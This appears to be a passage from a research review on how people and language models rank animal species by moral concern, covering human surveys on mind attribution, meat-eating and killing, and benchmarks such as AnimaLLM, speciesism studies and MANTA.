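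### Evolutionary distance

Researchers can measure an animal's similarity to humans by evolutionary distance, meaning how long ago its ancestors separated from ours, instead of relying on people's own judgements. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, recruited 3,500 people for an online survey of 52 species, including plants. Each person saw 22 pairs of photographs. Some chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they thought they could better understand, and others chose the one they would save from death. The researchers called these measures empathy and compassion, respectively.

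A species' score was the probability that people would choose it over another species drawn at random. Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 and compassion scores from 0.08 to 0.79. Both declined as evolutionary distance from humans increased, but compassion scores declined more slowly. The two scores had a correlation of 0.87.

The scores stopped falling at an estimated evolutionary distance from humans of about 611 million years for empathy and 565 million years for compassion, with wide margins of error. Evolutionary distance therefore does little to explain why people would favor one very distant relative over another. People were also much less willing to save the tick than its distance predicted, and more willing to save the great white shark and the oak.

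Miralles and colleagues suggest that people respond to visible features they share with an animal, such as a head and a body with a front and a back. Close relatives usually share more of these features with us, which would explain why evolutionary distance predicts concern even if people know nothing about ancestry. An exception is the coelacanth, a rare deep-sea fish that is more closely related to humans than to trout but looks much more like a trout.

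People favor dogs over pigs and see dogs as more like themselves, although the two species are equally distant relatives of humans. Evolutionary distance therefore can't explain the preference, and perceived similarity must depend on something besides ancestry, perhaps how dogs behave around people or how people have learned to think of them.

### Why people favor dogs over pigs

Gradidge's thesis tests several explanations for the preference for dogs: familiarity, similarity to humans, the animal's status as a pet or a source of profit, and self-relevance, meaning how much people eat the animal and enjoy eating it. The first study, which Gradidge, Zawisza and colleagues (2022) also published as *Farmyard Animal or Best Friend?*, measured all of these in one survey. Participants rated dogs and pigs on warmth (warm, well-intentioned and friendly) and competence (competent, skillful and intelligent).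 Neither rating directly measures moral status, but later experiments in the thesis also measured people's willingness to help or harm an animal.

| Average rating | Dogs | Pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (1 to 5) | 4.19 | 3.06 |
| Similarity to humans (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.10 |
| Warmth (3 to 15) | 13.14 | 10.68 |
| Competence (3 to 15) | 12.45 | 10.80 |

Regressions on 212 participants, most of them women, tested which factors predicted how warm and competent people rated dogs and pigs, with the other factors held constant. People who found dogs more familiar rated them warmer but not more competent, while those who found pigs more familiar rated them more competent but not significantly warmer. Similarity to humans predicted higher warmth and competence ratings for both animals, as did pet status. The results for profit status and self-relevance were mixed.

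Although similarity was consistently associated with warmth, it accounts for only about a tenth of the 2.46-point gap in warmth between dogs and pigs. A one-point difference in similarity went with a difference of 0.4 to 0.5 points in warmth, and dogs scored only 0.57 points higher than pigs on similarity. Dogs' lead in familiarity was twice as large. By the same calculation, familiarity accounts for about a quarter of the gap using the result for dogs, but only a tenth using the result for pigs, which was not statistically significant. These are rough estimates based on correlations, but they suggest that similarity and familiarity each leave most of the gap unexplained.

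### Experiments on familiarity and similarity

Gradidge then tried to change familiarity experimentally, using animals that participants did not recognize, such as the tree kangaroo, to avoid existing opinions about dogs and pigs. One method asked participants to imagine meeting and interacting with the animal, and another showed them nine photographs of it. Gradidge concluded that these methods failed to make the animals feel familiar, and three further pilot studies of revised versions did not solve the problem. In the main experiment, the attempt to change familiarity had almost no effect on participants' opinions, but this is weak evidence about familiarity itself because the attempt had not worked.

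Imagined contact was more successful in an experiment by Auger and Amiot, which Gradidge describes. Imagining an interaction with dogs and cows increased people's sense of connection with animals and their intentions to treat animals well. However, Auger and Amiot measured attitudes to animals in general or to broad groups such as farm animals. If contact raises concern for every species equally, it raises people's ratings without changing their order. It remains unclear whether greater familiarity with one species would move it up the ranking.

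Similarity was easier to change than familiarity. Participants read that an animal was either similar or dissimilar to humans in behaviour, intelligence, sociality and emotionality. In one experiment the animal was a tree kangaroo, and in another it was a dog or a pig. In both, those who read that it was similar rated it warmer and more competent. They were also more willing to help dogs and pigs, but not tree kangaroos. Reading about similarity also made participants less willing to harm dogs and pigs, although few had been willing to begin with.

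Separate experiments gave less support to the other explanations. Imagining the animal as food had no clear effect on how warm or competent it seemed, while describing it as a pet made it seem slightly warmer but no more competent. Gradidge therefore concludes that similarity is the best-supported cause of the preference for dogs over pigs.

The experiments don't show that similarity has an effect independent of perceived mind, because a text that describes an animal as similar to humans in intelligence and emotionality also implies that it has a rich mind. The effect on competence is especially hard to interpret, because the competence scale measures how intelligent people think the animal is. A clearer test would describe physical similarities, such as the shape of an animal's face or hands, and check whether moral concern rises even if people don't attribute more of a mind to the animal.

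## How eating, keeping and fearing animals change people's rankings

Whether people eat an animal, keep it as a pet or kill it as a pest can change how much mind they see in it and how much that mind counts when they judge its moral status. Experiments support the first effect, but the shifts are small. Much of the gap in moral status between dogs and pigs remains even though people rate their minds almost equally.

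### Seeing less mind in animals used for food

Most people enjoy meat and dislike harming animals, a conflict that psychologists call the meat paradox. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) suggests that people might relieve the resulting discomfort, or cognitive dissonance, without giving up meat by seeing less mind in the animals they eat. This response, known as mind denial, can relieve the discomfort because harming an animal seems less bad when the animal seems less able to feel and understand.

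The first of their three studies tested whether people see less mind in the animals they are willing to eat. In Australia, 63 meat-eating students rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities. They also rated how willing they would be to eat each animal, how bad they would feel about eating it and how wrong it would be. Across the animals, perceived mind correlated at −0.42 with willingness to eat the animal, 0.77 with feeling bad about it and 0.80 with judging it wrong. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the study with 959 meat-eaters and found correlations of −0.45, 0.80 and 0.83.

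These correlations compare animals. When Jacobs and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings and compared participants, people who saw more mind in animals were hardly less willing to eat them (a correlation of −0.06). This may be why Possidónio and colleagues, who also compared participants, found no link between perceived mind and edibility. Jacobs and colleagues instead attribute that result to the Portuguese survey including too many mammals and birds.

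The link across animals also doesn't show that eating an animal lowers its perceived mind, since people may prefer to eat animals they think have little mind. In their second study, Bastian and colleagues therefore varied what people read about an animal's fate. They showed 66 meat-eating students pictures of a cow and a sheep on grass. The students read that the first animal would move to another paddock to graze and that the second would go to an abattoir to become meat. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the grazing animal an average mind rating of 4.30 and the one going to slaughter 4.08. Jacobs and colleagues found a slightly smaller drop, from 4.81 to 4.66. But in both versions participants rated the animal going to slaughter second, so ratings might have fallen just because they were rating another animal.

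The third study makes that explanation less likely. In it, 120 students who had agreed to eat whatever food the researchers gave them first rated the mind of a cow or a sheep. Later they learned whether they would be tasting roast meat or apples. With that food in front of them, they wrote an essay about how the other animal's meat reaches the supermarket, then rated that animal's mind. Among those expecting to eat its meat, the average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03. Among those expecting apples, it hardly changed (4.40 to 4.38), so rating a second animal and thinking about where meat comes from were not enough to lower the ratings.

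There is less evidence that seeing less mind in an animal relieves people's discomfort about eating it. Participants whose ratings of the animal's mind fell further reported slightly less negative emotion (a correlation of −0.19), but those expecting to eat meat did not feel significantly worse than those expecting apples. Bastian and colleagues had expected this result because participants rated the animal's mind before they reported their mood. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat the third study, so the claim still depends on a weak correlation in one sample.

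The shifts are also too small to reorder most species. The 0.15-point drop in the larger experiment is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the 32 animals' average mind ratings, although the two studies used different lists of capacities. But participants already knew that people eat cows and sheep, so the experiment measured only the effect of a reminder. Bastian and colleagues suggest that a lifetime of eating meat could more permanently change how people see an animal, and their experiments can't show by how much.

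Eating meat may also more directly lower the moral status people give an animal. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave participants dried beef or dried nuts and then asked them about a cow. Those who ate beef gave the cow less moral status and felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general. Eating beef also reduced the cow's perceived capacity to suffer, but only indirectly.

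### When an animal's intelligence counts for less

Meat-eaters could also acknowledge a pig's intelligence but give it little weight. Piazza and Loughnan tested this in three studies. They expected people to treat intelligence as morally significant more readily in animals they did not already think of as food. They concluded that animals' minds matter less to people when the question concerns their own meat-eating.

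People who discount the pig's mind in this way still rate it highly, unlike people who deny it. Controlling for how much mind people see in an animal should therefore remove the effect of mind denial on moral status, but not the effect of discounting.

How people see an animal can also affect their appetite for it. According to *Why people eat animals*, people find the same meat less appetizing when they know it comes from a baby animal rather than an adult.

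### Vegetarians and vegans compared with omnivores

If people see less mind in food animals because they want to keep eating them, vegetarians and vegans should not share this bias. *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern* reports two studies that compare vegetarians' and vegans' views of a wide range of animals with those of omnivores.

In the first study, 22 omnivores and 19 vegetarians or vegans, all students at the University of York, placed photographs of animals along a scale from 0 to 100, once for experience and once for agency. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.90, so the researchers added them into a single mind score from 0 to 200. They paired four food animals with similar animals that they classed as non-food: pig with dog, cow with horse, tuna with dogfish, and chicken with peacock.

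Vegetarians and vegans rated these eight animals about 20 points higher than omnivores did. But both groups rated the food animals lower than the others, by an average of 12 points, and the gap was not significantly larger among omnivores. The researchers had expected vegetarians and vegans to rate the two kinds of animal about equally, as earlier studies had found.

This result suggests that a motive to keep eating meat isn't the whole reason people see less mind in food animals, but the evidence is weak because a sample of 41 could easily miss a difference between the groups. Vegetarians may also keep impressions they formed while they ate meat, and only eight of the 19 gave ethics or animal welfare as their main reason for avoiding meat.

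Diet made much less difference than an animal's relatedness to humans. Chimpanzees, dogs, cows, pigs and horses scored 87 points more than tuna, dogfish, spiders and flies, while vegetarians and vegans rated these nine animals 14 points higher than omnivores did. The students also rated chickens and frogs at three stages of life, giving eggs and frogspawn an average of 9 points, chicks and tadpoles 51, and adults 78. The difference between the diet groups in these ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

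The second study measured moral standing directly. In it, 73 omnivores and 73 vegetarians or vegans in Britain rated five animals that people usually like (dog, rabbit, robin, ladybird and butterfly) and five that people usually dislike (skunk, rat, snake, wasp and spider). On a scale from 4 to 28, the ten animals' moral standing averaged 25.2 among vegetarians and vegans and 21.4 among omnivores. Vegetarians and vegans rated every animal except dogs higher than omnivores did. Dogs were the exception because both groups rated them near the top of the scale.

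With perceived mind held constant, omnivores also gave the usually liked animals about 4.5 points more moral standing than the disliked ones, while vegetarians and vegans gave them only 1.7 points more. Each extra point of perceived mind, on a scale from 5 to 35, went with 0.44 more points of moral standing, so the gap among omnivores was as large as the one that went with about ten points of perceived mind. A language model that rated wasps almost as highly as ladybirds would resemble the vegetarians and vegans more than the omnivores.

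Vegetarians and vegans also said they liked four of the five usually disliked animals more than omnivores did. They may grant rats and spiders more moral standing partly because they do not dislike them much.

These differences extended to animals that hardly anyone in Britain eats. This could mean that people who already see more mind in animals are more likely to stop eating them, because if giving up meat changed how people see animals, the effect should be largest for the animals they used to eat. The researchers acknowledge that a change of view about food animals could also spread to other species.

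*Are we smart enough to remember how smart animals are?* describes experiments on how people remember information about animals' minds. After a week, both meat eaters and people who did not eat meat showed signs of a bias toward remembering animals as having less mind.

### Killing for food, research or pest control

Whether people accept killing an animal depends on the purpose as well as the species. In *Some animals are more equal than others*, Bradley, Mennie and colleagues (2020) developed the Animal Purpose Questionnaire to study both together. Respondents rate their agreement with killing each species for medical research, basic science, food production, pest control and other uses such as sport or ornament, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). After a pilot survey of 128 people, 419 completed an online version. Most of the 419 were British, and three quarters were women.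 The table shows the women's averages for three of the purposes. Men were more accepting of killing animals, but their answers followed a similar pattern.

| Agreement with killing, 1 to 5 (women) | Medical research | Food production | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.55 | 2.91 | 1.77 |
| Pig | 2.55 | 2.80 | 1.80 |
| Carp | 2.57 | 2.53 | 1.96 |
| Rabbit | 2.48 | 2.23 | 1.96 |
| Frog | 2.54 | 1.88 | 2.15 |
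| Snake | 2.50 | 1.70 | 2.58 |
| Rat | 2.82 | 1.73 | 3.17 |
| Dog | 2.11 | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| Chimpanzee | 2.17 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
| Dolphin | 1.96 | 1.39 | 1.46 |

These women strongly preferred killing pigs to killing rats for food, but their preference was strongly reversed for pest control. They were least willing to accept killing dogs, chimpanzees and dolphins for all three purposes. People therefore protect a few species whatever the purpose, but their ranking of the others depends on why the animals are killed.

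An overall ranking from this questionnaire depends on which purposes it includes and how much each one counts. On average across all five purposes, respondents found killing rats the most acceptable. Counting food production twice and leaving out basic science would make chickens the most acceptable to kill. The answers may also reflect custom more than moral status, since few people in Britain have had reason to think of pigs as pests.

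A follow-up study, *Attitudes to animal use of named species for different purposes* (Marriott and Cassaday, 2022), surveyed 320 people and also asked how much they liked each species. It divided 12 species into pets (cat, dog, horse and rabbit), "profit" animals (chicken, cow, deer and shrimp) and pests (pigeon, rat, spider and wasp). Participants strongly liked the pets, moderately liked the profit animals and disliked the pests. They objected most to killing pets, but their average agreement with killing did not differ significantly between profit animals and pests.

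Being better liked than pests therefore gave chickens and cows no clear protection. Marriott and Cassaday suggest that mind denial may cancel this advantage, but they did not measure perceived mind. The averages also combine different reasons for killing. Participants were most accepting of killing chickens, cows and shrimp for food, and of killing pests for medical research, so the two groups could have similar averages even if participants did not give them the same moral status.

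### Pets, wild animals, farm animals and laboratory animals in China

Most of these participants lived in Britain, the United States or Australia, and people in different countries regard different animals as food. Even between two English-speaking samples, Jacobs and colleagues noticed that Australians seemed to rate kangaroos as more edible than Americans did.

*Chinese College Students' Attitudes towards Animal Welfare* (Platto, Serres and Ai, 2022) surveyed 5,795 students across China. Support for the idea that animals are sentient was highest for dogs (82%), followed by cats (79%), wild animals (77%), farm animals (74%) and laboratory animals (73%). Support for basic welfare standards was 79% for both pets and wild animals, 78% for farm animals and 71% for laboratory animals.

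Pets rank high, as they do in the Western surveys, but the differences are small. The survey ran from January to September 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic had drawn attention to the wildlife trade. Platto and colleagues think this attention may have increased concern for wild animals. Because the students rated broad groups, their answers can't show whether they would rank individual species in the same order as people elsewhere.

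Species alone probably doesn't explain the low rating for laboratory animals. Platto and colleagues defined this group as monkeys, mice and dogs when they designed the questionnaire. If the students had the same animals in mind, they gave a low sentience rating to a group that included dogs when it was labelled "laboratory animals". They were also less certain about laboratory animals, answering "I do not know" to 26% of the sentience questions, compared with 13% for dogs.

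### Animals that harm people

People also tend to give less moral status to animals they consider harmful. *Cruel nature* (Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) found that harmfulness lowered the moral status people gave an animal, independently of its intelligence and its capacity to feel pain or pleasure. The effect came mainly from the animal's harmful disposition rather than its agency in causing harm, and worked mostly through people's concern for human welfare.

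The answers about snakes and frogs in the survey by Bradley and colleagues fit this account. Women accepted killing snakes and frogs about equally for medical research, but they were more willing to accept killing snakes than frogs for pest control, whose stated purpose is to remove animals that adversely affect people. Perceived mind probably doesn't explain the difference, because people usually rate the minds of reptiles and amphibians about the same.

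Harmfulness doesn't always seem to have a large effect. The results for dangerousness were weak in the Portuguese photograph survey, and people were willing to save the great white shark. People may care less about an animal's harmfulness when they don't expect to meet it.

### What beliefs about mind leave unexplained

Caviola and colleagues tested whether beliefs about the minds of different species could explain why people treat them unequally. They asked 140 Americans to divide 100 points between two charities, each of which could spare one individual a day of pain and suffering for $10. The researchers then donated $100 according to the answers. Participants also rated each kind of being's intelligence and capacity to suffer from 0 to 100, and were told to be as biologically accurate as possible.

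| Average | Points received | Intelligence | Capacity to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 69 | 55 | 91 |
| Pigs | 31 | 51 | 87 |
| Humans with severe mental disabilities | 72 | 54 | 90 |
| Chimpanzees | 28 | 67 | 92 |

Participants gave dogs more than twice as many points as pigs, although they rated the two only about four points apart on each capacity. The comparison between chimpanzees and the disabled humans is stronger evidence that something besides perceived mental capacity matters. Participants thought chimpanzees were more intelligent than the humans and at least as capable of suffering, but gave the humans far more points.

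Beliefs about mind did affect some of the decisions. People who thought pigs were more capable of suffering gave them more points. Beliefs about intelligence predicted how people divided the points between chimpanzees and disabled humans, but not between dogs and pigs. This fits the idea that people discount the intelligence of animals they eat, but the sample was too small to confirm it.

Participants' scores on the Speciesism Scale predicted how they divided the points, even after accounting for these beliefs, empathy and several other traits. On this questionnaire, which researchers have since given to language models, respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want". Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism itself partly explains the unequal donations.

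However, a high score on the scale doesn't explain why someone favors dogs over pigs. Familiarity, perceived similarity to humans, cuteness and the use of pigs as food could all contribute, and the study did not separate them. The two ratings may also not capture other beliefs about the animals' minds, such as how lonely or frightened each would be. Caviola and colleagues add that people's intuitive impressions may be more biased than the answers they give when asked to be accurate. Some of the preference for dogs could therefore still come from how people perceive the animals' minds, even though they rated dogs and pigs so similarly.

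## The species orderings in models' answers to direct questions

Language models' answers usually show the most concern for pets and admired wild animals, less for farmed mammals, birds and fish, and the least for invertebrates such as shrimp. This order broadly resembles the one in human surveys. However, most questions researchers have asked models mention how people use the animal as well as its species, and that use may explain much of the order.

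### Questions about 17 animals

Ghose, Tse and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI*, made an early attempt to score models' concern for animals species by species. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 with a system called AnimaLLM, inserting the names of 17 animals, from dogs and dolphins to shrimp and ants, into 24 question templates. Some templates ask whether it is okay to eat the animal, experiment on it or put it in a zoo. Others ask for recipes, help designing a meat farm, or comments on a story in which a man takes two animals from a slaughterhouse to a sanctuary.

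Each model answered every question from eight perspectives. One was its default, with no instruction to take a particular view. The others were the animal's own perspective, four ethical theories, a view that values animals only for their usefulness to people, and public opinion in mainly English-speaking countries. This produced 24 × 17 × 8 = 3,264 answers per model. ChatGPT 4 then graded each answer from 0 to 100 for how much consideration it gave to the animal's own perspective.

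Both models gave more favorable answers about cats, dogs, dolphins and monkeys than about chickens, fish, cows, pigs and ducks. On most templates, ants, spiders, crabs, lobsters and shrimp received far less consideration than vertebrates, and shrimp received the least.

The size of these gaps depended on the perspective, as ChatGPT 4's average scores for five of the animals show.

| Perspective | Dog | Cow | Chicken | Pig | Shrimp |
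|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to people | 51 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Public opinion | 92 | 54 | 57 | 45 | 23 |
| Utilitarian ethics | 96 | 91 | 80 | 82 | 91 |
| Kantian ethics | 97 | 95 | 97 | 97 | 96 |
| Virtue ethics | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 95 |
| Care ethics | 96 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 94 |

When ChatGPT 4 answered on behalf of public opinion, dogs scored four times as high as shrimp. Under three of the ethical theories, all five animals scored high and almost the same. The instructions for these theories explicitly extended them to all sentient beings, so the high scores partly reflect the model following instructions. But the model was able to write considerately about shrimp, so inability doesn't explain why shrimp came last in other answers.

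### Grading a model with a model

ChatGPT 4 graded the answers and was also one of the two models tested, so AnimaLLM's scores reflect both the content of an answer and ChatGPT 4's assumptions about the animal. If it assumed that shrimp have little perspective to consider, it might score the same answer differently for shrimp and for dogs. It might also have favored its own answers over Claude's. Ghose and colleagues had some answers graded repeatedly and found that most received the same score each time, but this consistency doesn't rule out bias. They describe their results as preliminary and warn against treating them as a validated evaluation of either model.

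The high scores for shrimp under the ethical theories are evidence against the simplest form of this bias, in which the grader marks down every answer about shrimp. A better check would be to change only the animal's name in a finished answer and grade it again. Human graders could also score a sample, although they would have their own opinions of shrimp.

### Condemning the eating of chickens and supplying recipes

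Claude 2.1 answered that it is unethical or not okay to eat chickens and ducks, but when the researchers asked it for recipes for both, it supplied them, sometimes "happily". The table shows the scores for its default answers to three of the templates.

| Template | Dog | Chicken | Cow | Pig | Fish | Shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it problematic to eat this animal? | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
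| Is it okay to eat this animal? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give me some recipes for its meat | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two questions are nearly the same, yet chickens scored below pigs on one and far above them on the other. Each score is based on a single answer, and the grader may have caused some of the differences. Even so, a species' rank under one wording is poor evidence of its rank in general.

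The recipe requests divided the animals most clearly. All nine animals that people in Western countries commonly eat, including rabbits, crabs and lobsters, scored 0, while horses, mice and ants scored 100. For this request, an animal's use as food mattered more than how closely it is related to humans. Nearly half of the 24 templates are about eating, farming or slaughtering the animal, which may be why shrimp ranked below ants and spiders overall.

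Both models date from 2023. Nautilus' *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025) describes an informal retest of one template, about a meat farmer who poisons a neighbour's farm. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually raised no animal welfare issue when the farm held chickens, pigs, cows, horses, fish or shrimp. In November 2025, ChatGPT listed the fish's suffering and death among the ethical issues. But the models would still give recipes for the meat of any animal except cats and dogs. The retest covered only ChatGPT and Claude and produced no scores, so it can't show whether the gaps between species have narrowed.

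### Judging statements about the use of animals

Researchers can avoid a grader by making models choose between fixed labels. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues did this with 18 models in *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* (2026). The newest model was GPT-5, from August 2025. The paper is the published version of *Speciesism in AI*, with more models and a revised set of statements.

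In the first of the paper's three studies, the models judged 1,009 short statements that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and the researchers checked. Each describes a use of an animal in the first person and without disapproval, such as "Pheasant hunting is my favorite sport." The models labelled each statement as speciesist or not, and separately as morally wrong or acceptable. On average, they called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 37% morally wrong. In the 2025 version, with 17 models and 1,003 statements, the figures were 86% and 34%.

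Jotautaitė and colleagues counted every statement in the set as speciesist, so a model that applied the label to everything would have scored 100%. The 86% therefore doesn't show that models can tell speciesist statements from others. The 37% is more informative, but the first-person wording may have lowered it. They acknowledge that a model may read such a statement as the user's own opinion and avoid disagreeing. Models also differed widely, with Llama 3.3 70B condemning 56% of the statements and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20%.

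Despite these differences in level, the model families largely agreed about which animals and uses to condemn. They called 69.7% of the statements about rabbits morally wrong, more than for any other animal. In the 2025 version, Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models condemned 69% of the statements about rabbits and 27% of those about sheep, the lowest figure. Models in that version condemned 49% of the statements about fur, 38% of those about hunting, 30% about leather and 28% about meat. In the published version, they condemned 54% of the statements about fur, 50% about laboratory testing, 37% about hunting and 32% about food.

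### Whether species or use drives the order

Every statement names a species and a use, and some species appear more often with certain uses. Rabbits might therefore rank first because the statements about them concern fur and laboratory tests, and sheep might rank last because people mostly eat them or wear their skins.

How people use sheep could fully explain their 27%, which is close to the averages for meat and leather. Use explains the result for rabbits less easily. Even if every statement about rabbits had concerned fur, the use that models condemned most, the average for fur would predict about 54% instead of 69.7%. Something about rabbits, or about what the statements describe people doing to them, must have raised the figure. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest that rabbits' double role matters, because people keep them as companions as well as using them for meat, fur and tests.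 The researchers left out cats and dogs, so rabbits were also among the few pets in the set.

A clearer test would combine every species with every use in otherwise identical sentences. How an animal is used can matter even within one broad category of activity. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) found that models booking trips avoided the harmful options in 83% of trials in a dolphin-swim scenario but only 1% in a marine park scenario.

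### Writing about farmed and non-farmed animals

People seldom ask a chatbot to label statements, so Jotautaitė and colleagues also studied what models write. In their third study, they asked models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating three farmed animals (pig, cow and chicken) and three non-farmed animals (cat, dog and dolphin). Each model continued every phrase five times. Two people who did not know the hypothesis coded the answers and agreed 98.4% of the time, which makes these results easier to trust than a model's grades.

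| Result | Pig, cow and chicken | Cat, dog and dolphin |
|---|---|---|
| Main response, 2025 version (4 models) | 59.4% approved or did not object | 95% objected or refused |
| Main response, 2026 version (7 models) | 54.9% approved or did not object | 78.7% objected or refused |
| Euphemisms, 2026 version | 67% | 12.7% |
| Rationalizations of violence, 2026 version | 24.4% | 1.6% |

This difference matches which animals people in Western countries eat. Closeness to humans can't explain it, because pigs and cows are mammals, as are cats, dogs and dolphins. But the difference may not be entirely about moral status. Many places outlaw killing dolphins or selling dog meat, and a model may refuse to describe something because it is illegal. The published averages also combine the three animals in each group, so they don't show whether pigs fared better than chickens.

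The published version added Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025. If the results for the four original models stayed the same, these three objected to only about 57% of the prompts about cats, dogs and dolphins. The researchers had told the three models to respond factually and cover all relevant directions, because otherwise they tended to write stories. This instruction may have discouraged refusals, so the result does not necessarily mean that newer models give these animals less weight. In both versions, models very rarely went along with harming a non-farmed animal.

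Models disagreed more about the farmed animals. Most continued the phrases in a neutral or approving way, but Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to 71.1% of them. People may show a similar pattern. *What Makes Us React to the Abuse of Pets, Protected Animals* found that a person's general attitude towards animals has more influence on how obliged they feel to oppose abuse when the victims are farm animals than when they are pets or protected animals. If almost everyone objects to harming a dog, general attitudes can make little difference in that case.

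The same study asked models to respond to 15 stereotypes, several of which deny animals' abilities, such as the claim that fish don't feel pain. Models objected 58.9% of the time and gave a balanced discussion 40.4% of the time. They therefore often wrote approvingly about killing farmed animals without endorsing the claims about animals' minds that people sometimes use to justify it.

### Species results from newer models

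The most recent results by species come from *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models in May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Developers have released stronger models since then. The test, MANTA, consists of conversations with five user messages. In the first, the user asks a practical question that affects an animal without mentioning its welfare, such as which bark collar to buy. The user raises the animal's welfare in the second message and argues against it in the last three, for example by saying that higher standards would cost too much. Another model grades how well the tested model maintains its concern in its replies to the last three, from 0 (it abandons the concern) to 1 (it does not compromise).

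| Animal group | Average score, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Companion animals | 0.602 |
| Wild animals | 0.522 |
| Farmed animals | 0.462 |
| Invertebrates | 0.396 |

All seven models produced this order. Shrimp came last again, at 0.374, even though most of these models are much newer than those Ghose and colleagues tested. Models also rarely mentioned the welfare of shrimp or sardines before the user did.

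Comparing these groups does not isolate the effect of species, though. The companion group includes rats, snakes and even moose, while cod and haddock count as wild animals. The conversations also differ in topic, since many about dogs concern pet care and many about shrimp concern cooking. Models stopped expressing concern for animals most readily in conversations about food service and live food preparation.

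Luong and colleagues compared conversations that used the same scenario with different animals, to separate the effect of the animal from that of the situation. The average difference was only 0.027, compared with 0.206 between companion animals and invertebrates. This suggests that the situation accounts for much of the gap between the groups. But they used only animals that plausibly fit each scenario, such as rabbits and foxes for fur, or crayfish and shrimp for live seafood. Comparing such similar animals would understate the difference between a dog and a shrimp.

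Using models as graders is also still a problem. Three experts scored 40 of Claude Opus 4.7's conversations, and their scores for the last three messages had a correlation of 0.47 with the grader's. The experts agreed even less with one another (0.21), so their scores aren't a firm standard either. The grader's scores were on average 0.27 points higher than the experts', which is more than the difference between companion animals and invertebrates. If the grader scored every species higher by the same amount, the order would stay the same, but these checks don't show whether that happened.

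*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) introduces another test, ANIMA, which has 26 questions on subjects from farming to urban planning but does not produce an order of species. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* describes a leaderboard that scores models on 13 criteria, including whether they show less concern for unfamiliar or unattractive species. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had the worst. The leaderboard's developers attribute the change to an instruction about harm to animals in the principles that Anthropic wrote for the newer model. A model's general concern for animals can evidently change a great deal between versions, even if its order of species does not.

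### The models' order beside the human one

Models and people largely agree about the top and bottom of the ranking. Both usually favor dogs and cats, and both give insects, spiders and crustaceans much less consideration than mammals.

In the middle of the ranking, the models' order looks more like people's judgements about killing animals than their ratings of animals' minds. People attribute more mind to mammals than to birds or fish, but models often treat pigs and cows much like chickens. The women who answered the Animal Purpose Questionnaire found killing pigs and chickens for food about equally acceptable, killing rabbits less acceptable and killing dogs much less acceptable. Models also tend to condemn the use of rabbits more than the use of sheep, which fits the women's greater reluctance about rabbits.

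The low rank of shrimp fits the same pattern. In the Portuguese photograph survey, people wanted to care for crustaceans more than for insects or arachnids, but were also much more willing to accept killing them for food. A model that ranks shrimp below ants and spiders therefore matches people's answers about killing for food but not their answers about care.

People's preference for dogs over pigs is less consistent in models. It is strong when models write about killing the two animals, but Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models were mostly neutral about which to save from a sinking boat. Models may have learned that people talk differently about killing pigs and killing dogs without applying that distinction when choosing which animal to save.

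People have also answered the boat dilemma, but there are no human answers for AnimaLLM, MANTA, or the tests in which models judge statements or continue phrases. Results from those tests can be compared with human surveys on the order of species, but not on how high each species scores. For instance, ChatGPT 4's score of 23 for shrimp under "public opinion" is one model's grade for its own imitation of the public, and real members of the public might have scored higher or lower.

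## How much mind models attribute to animals and how much weight they give it

A model that ranks chickens low may attribute little mind to them, or it may attribute a lot of mind to them but give it little weight. Researchers have studied these two possibilities in different models with different questions. Three small models rated animals' minds lower on average than people did, but the models differed widely from one another. In dilemmas that state how capable each individual is, seven larger models gave much more weight to capacity and much less to species than people do. When the dilemmas don't mention capacity, the same seven models put humans even further ahead of dogs and pigs than people do.

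### Mind ratings from three small models

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of mind ratings in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. They asked three small models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, to rate how far animals, chatbots, technology and natural things such as mountains have mental capacities, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much). Each model answered every question 100 times. Five hundred Americans in an online panel answered the same questions in 2023, except for those about humans.

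| Average rating, 0 to 10 | People | Three models combined | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 6.23 | 3.02 | 2.92 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 5.65 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.36 | 2.26 | 5.73 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 4.84 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Humans | not asked | 7.00 | 6.91 | 6.64 | 7.72 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models attribute too little mind to animals by human standards, because the models' combined ratings match people's for everything except animals. But no single model shows this pattern. Llama's average for animals was almost the same as people's, while its average for technology was nearly 3 points higher. Both Gemma models rated animals about 3 points lower than people did, and they rated technology lower too. The combined ratings for technology closely match people's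 because Llama's high ratings and the Gemma models' low ones average out.

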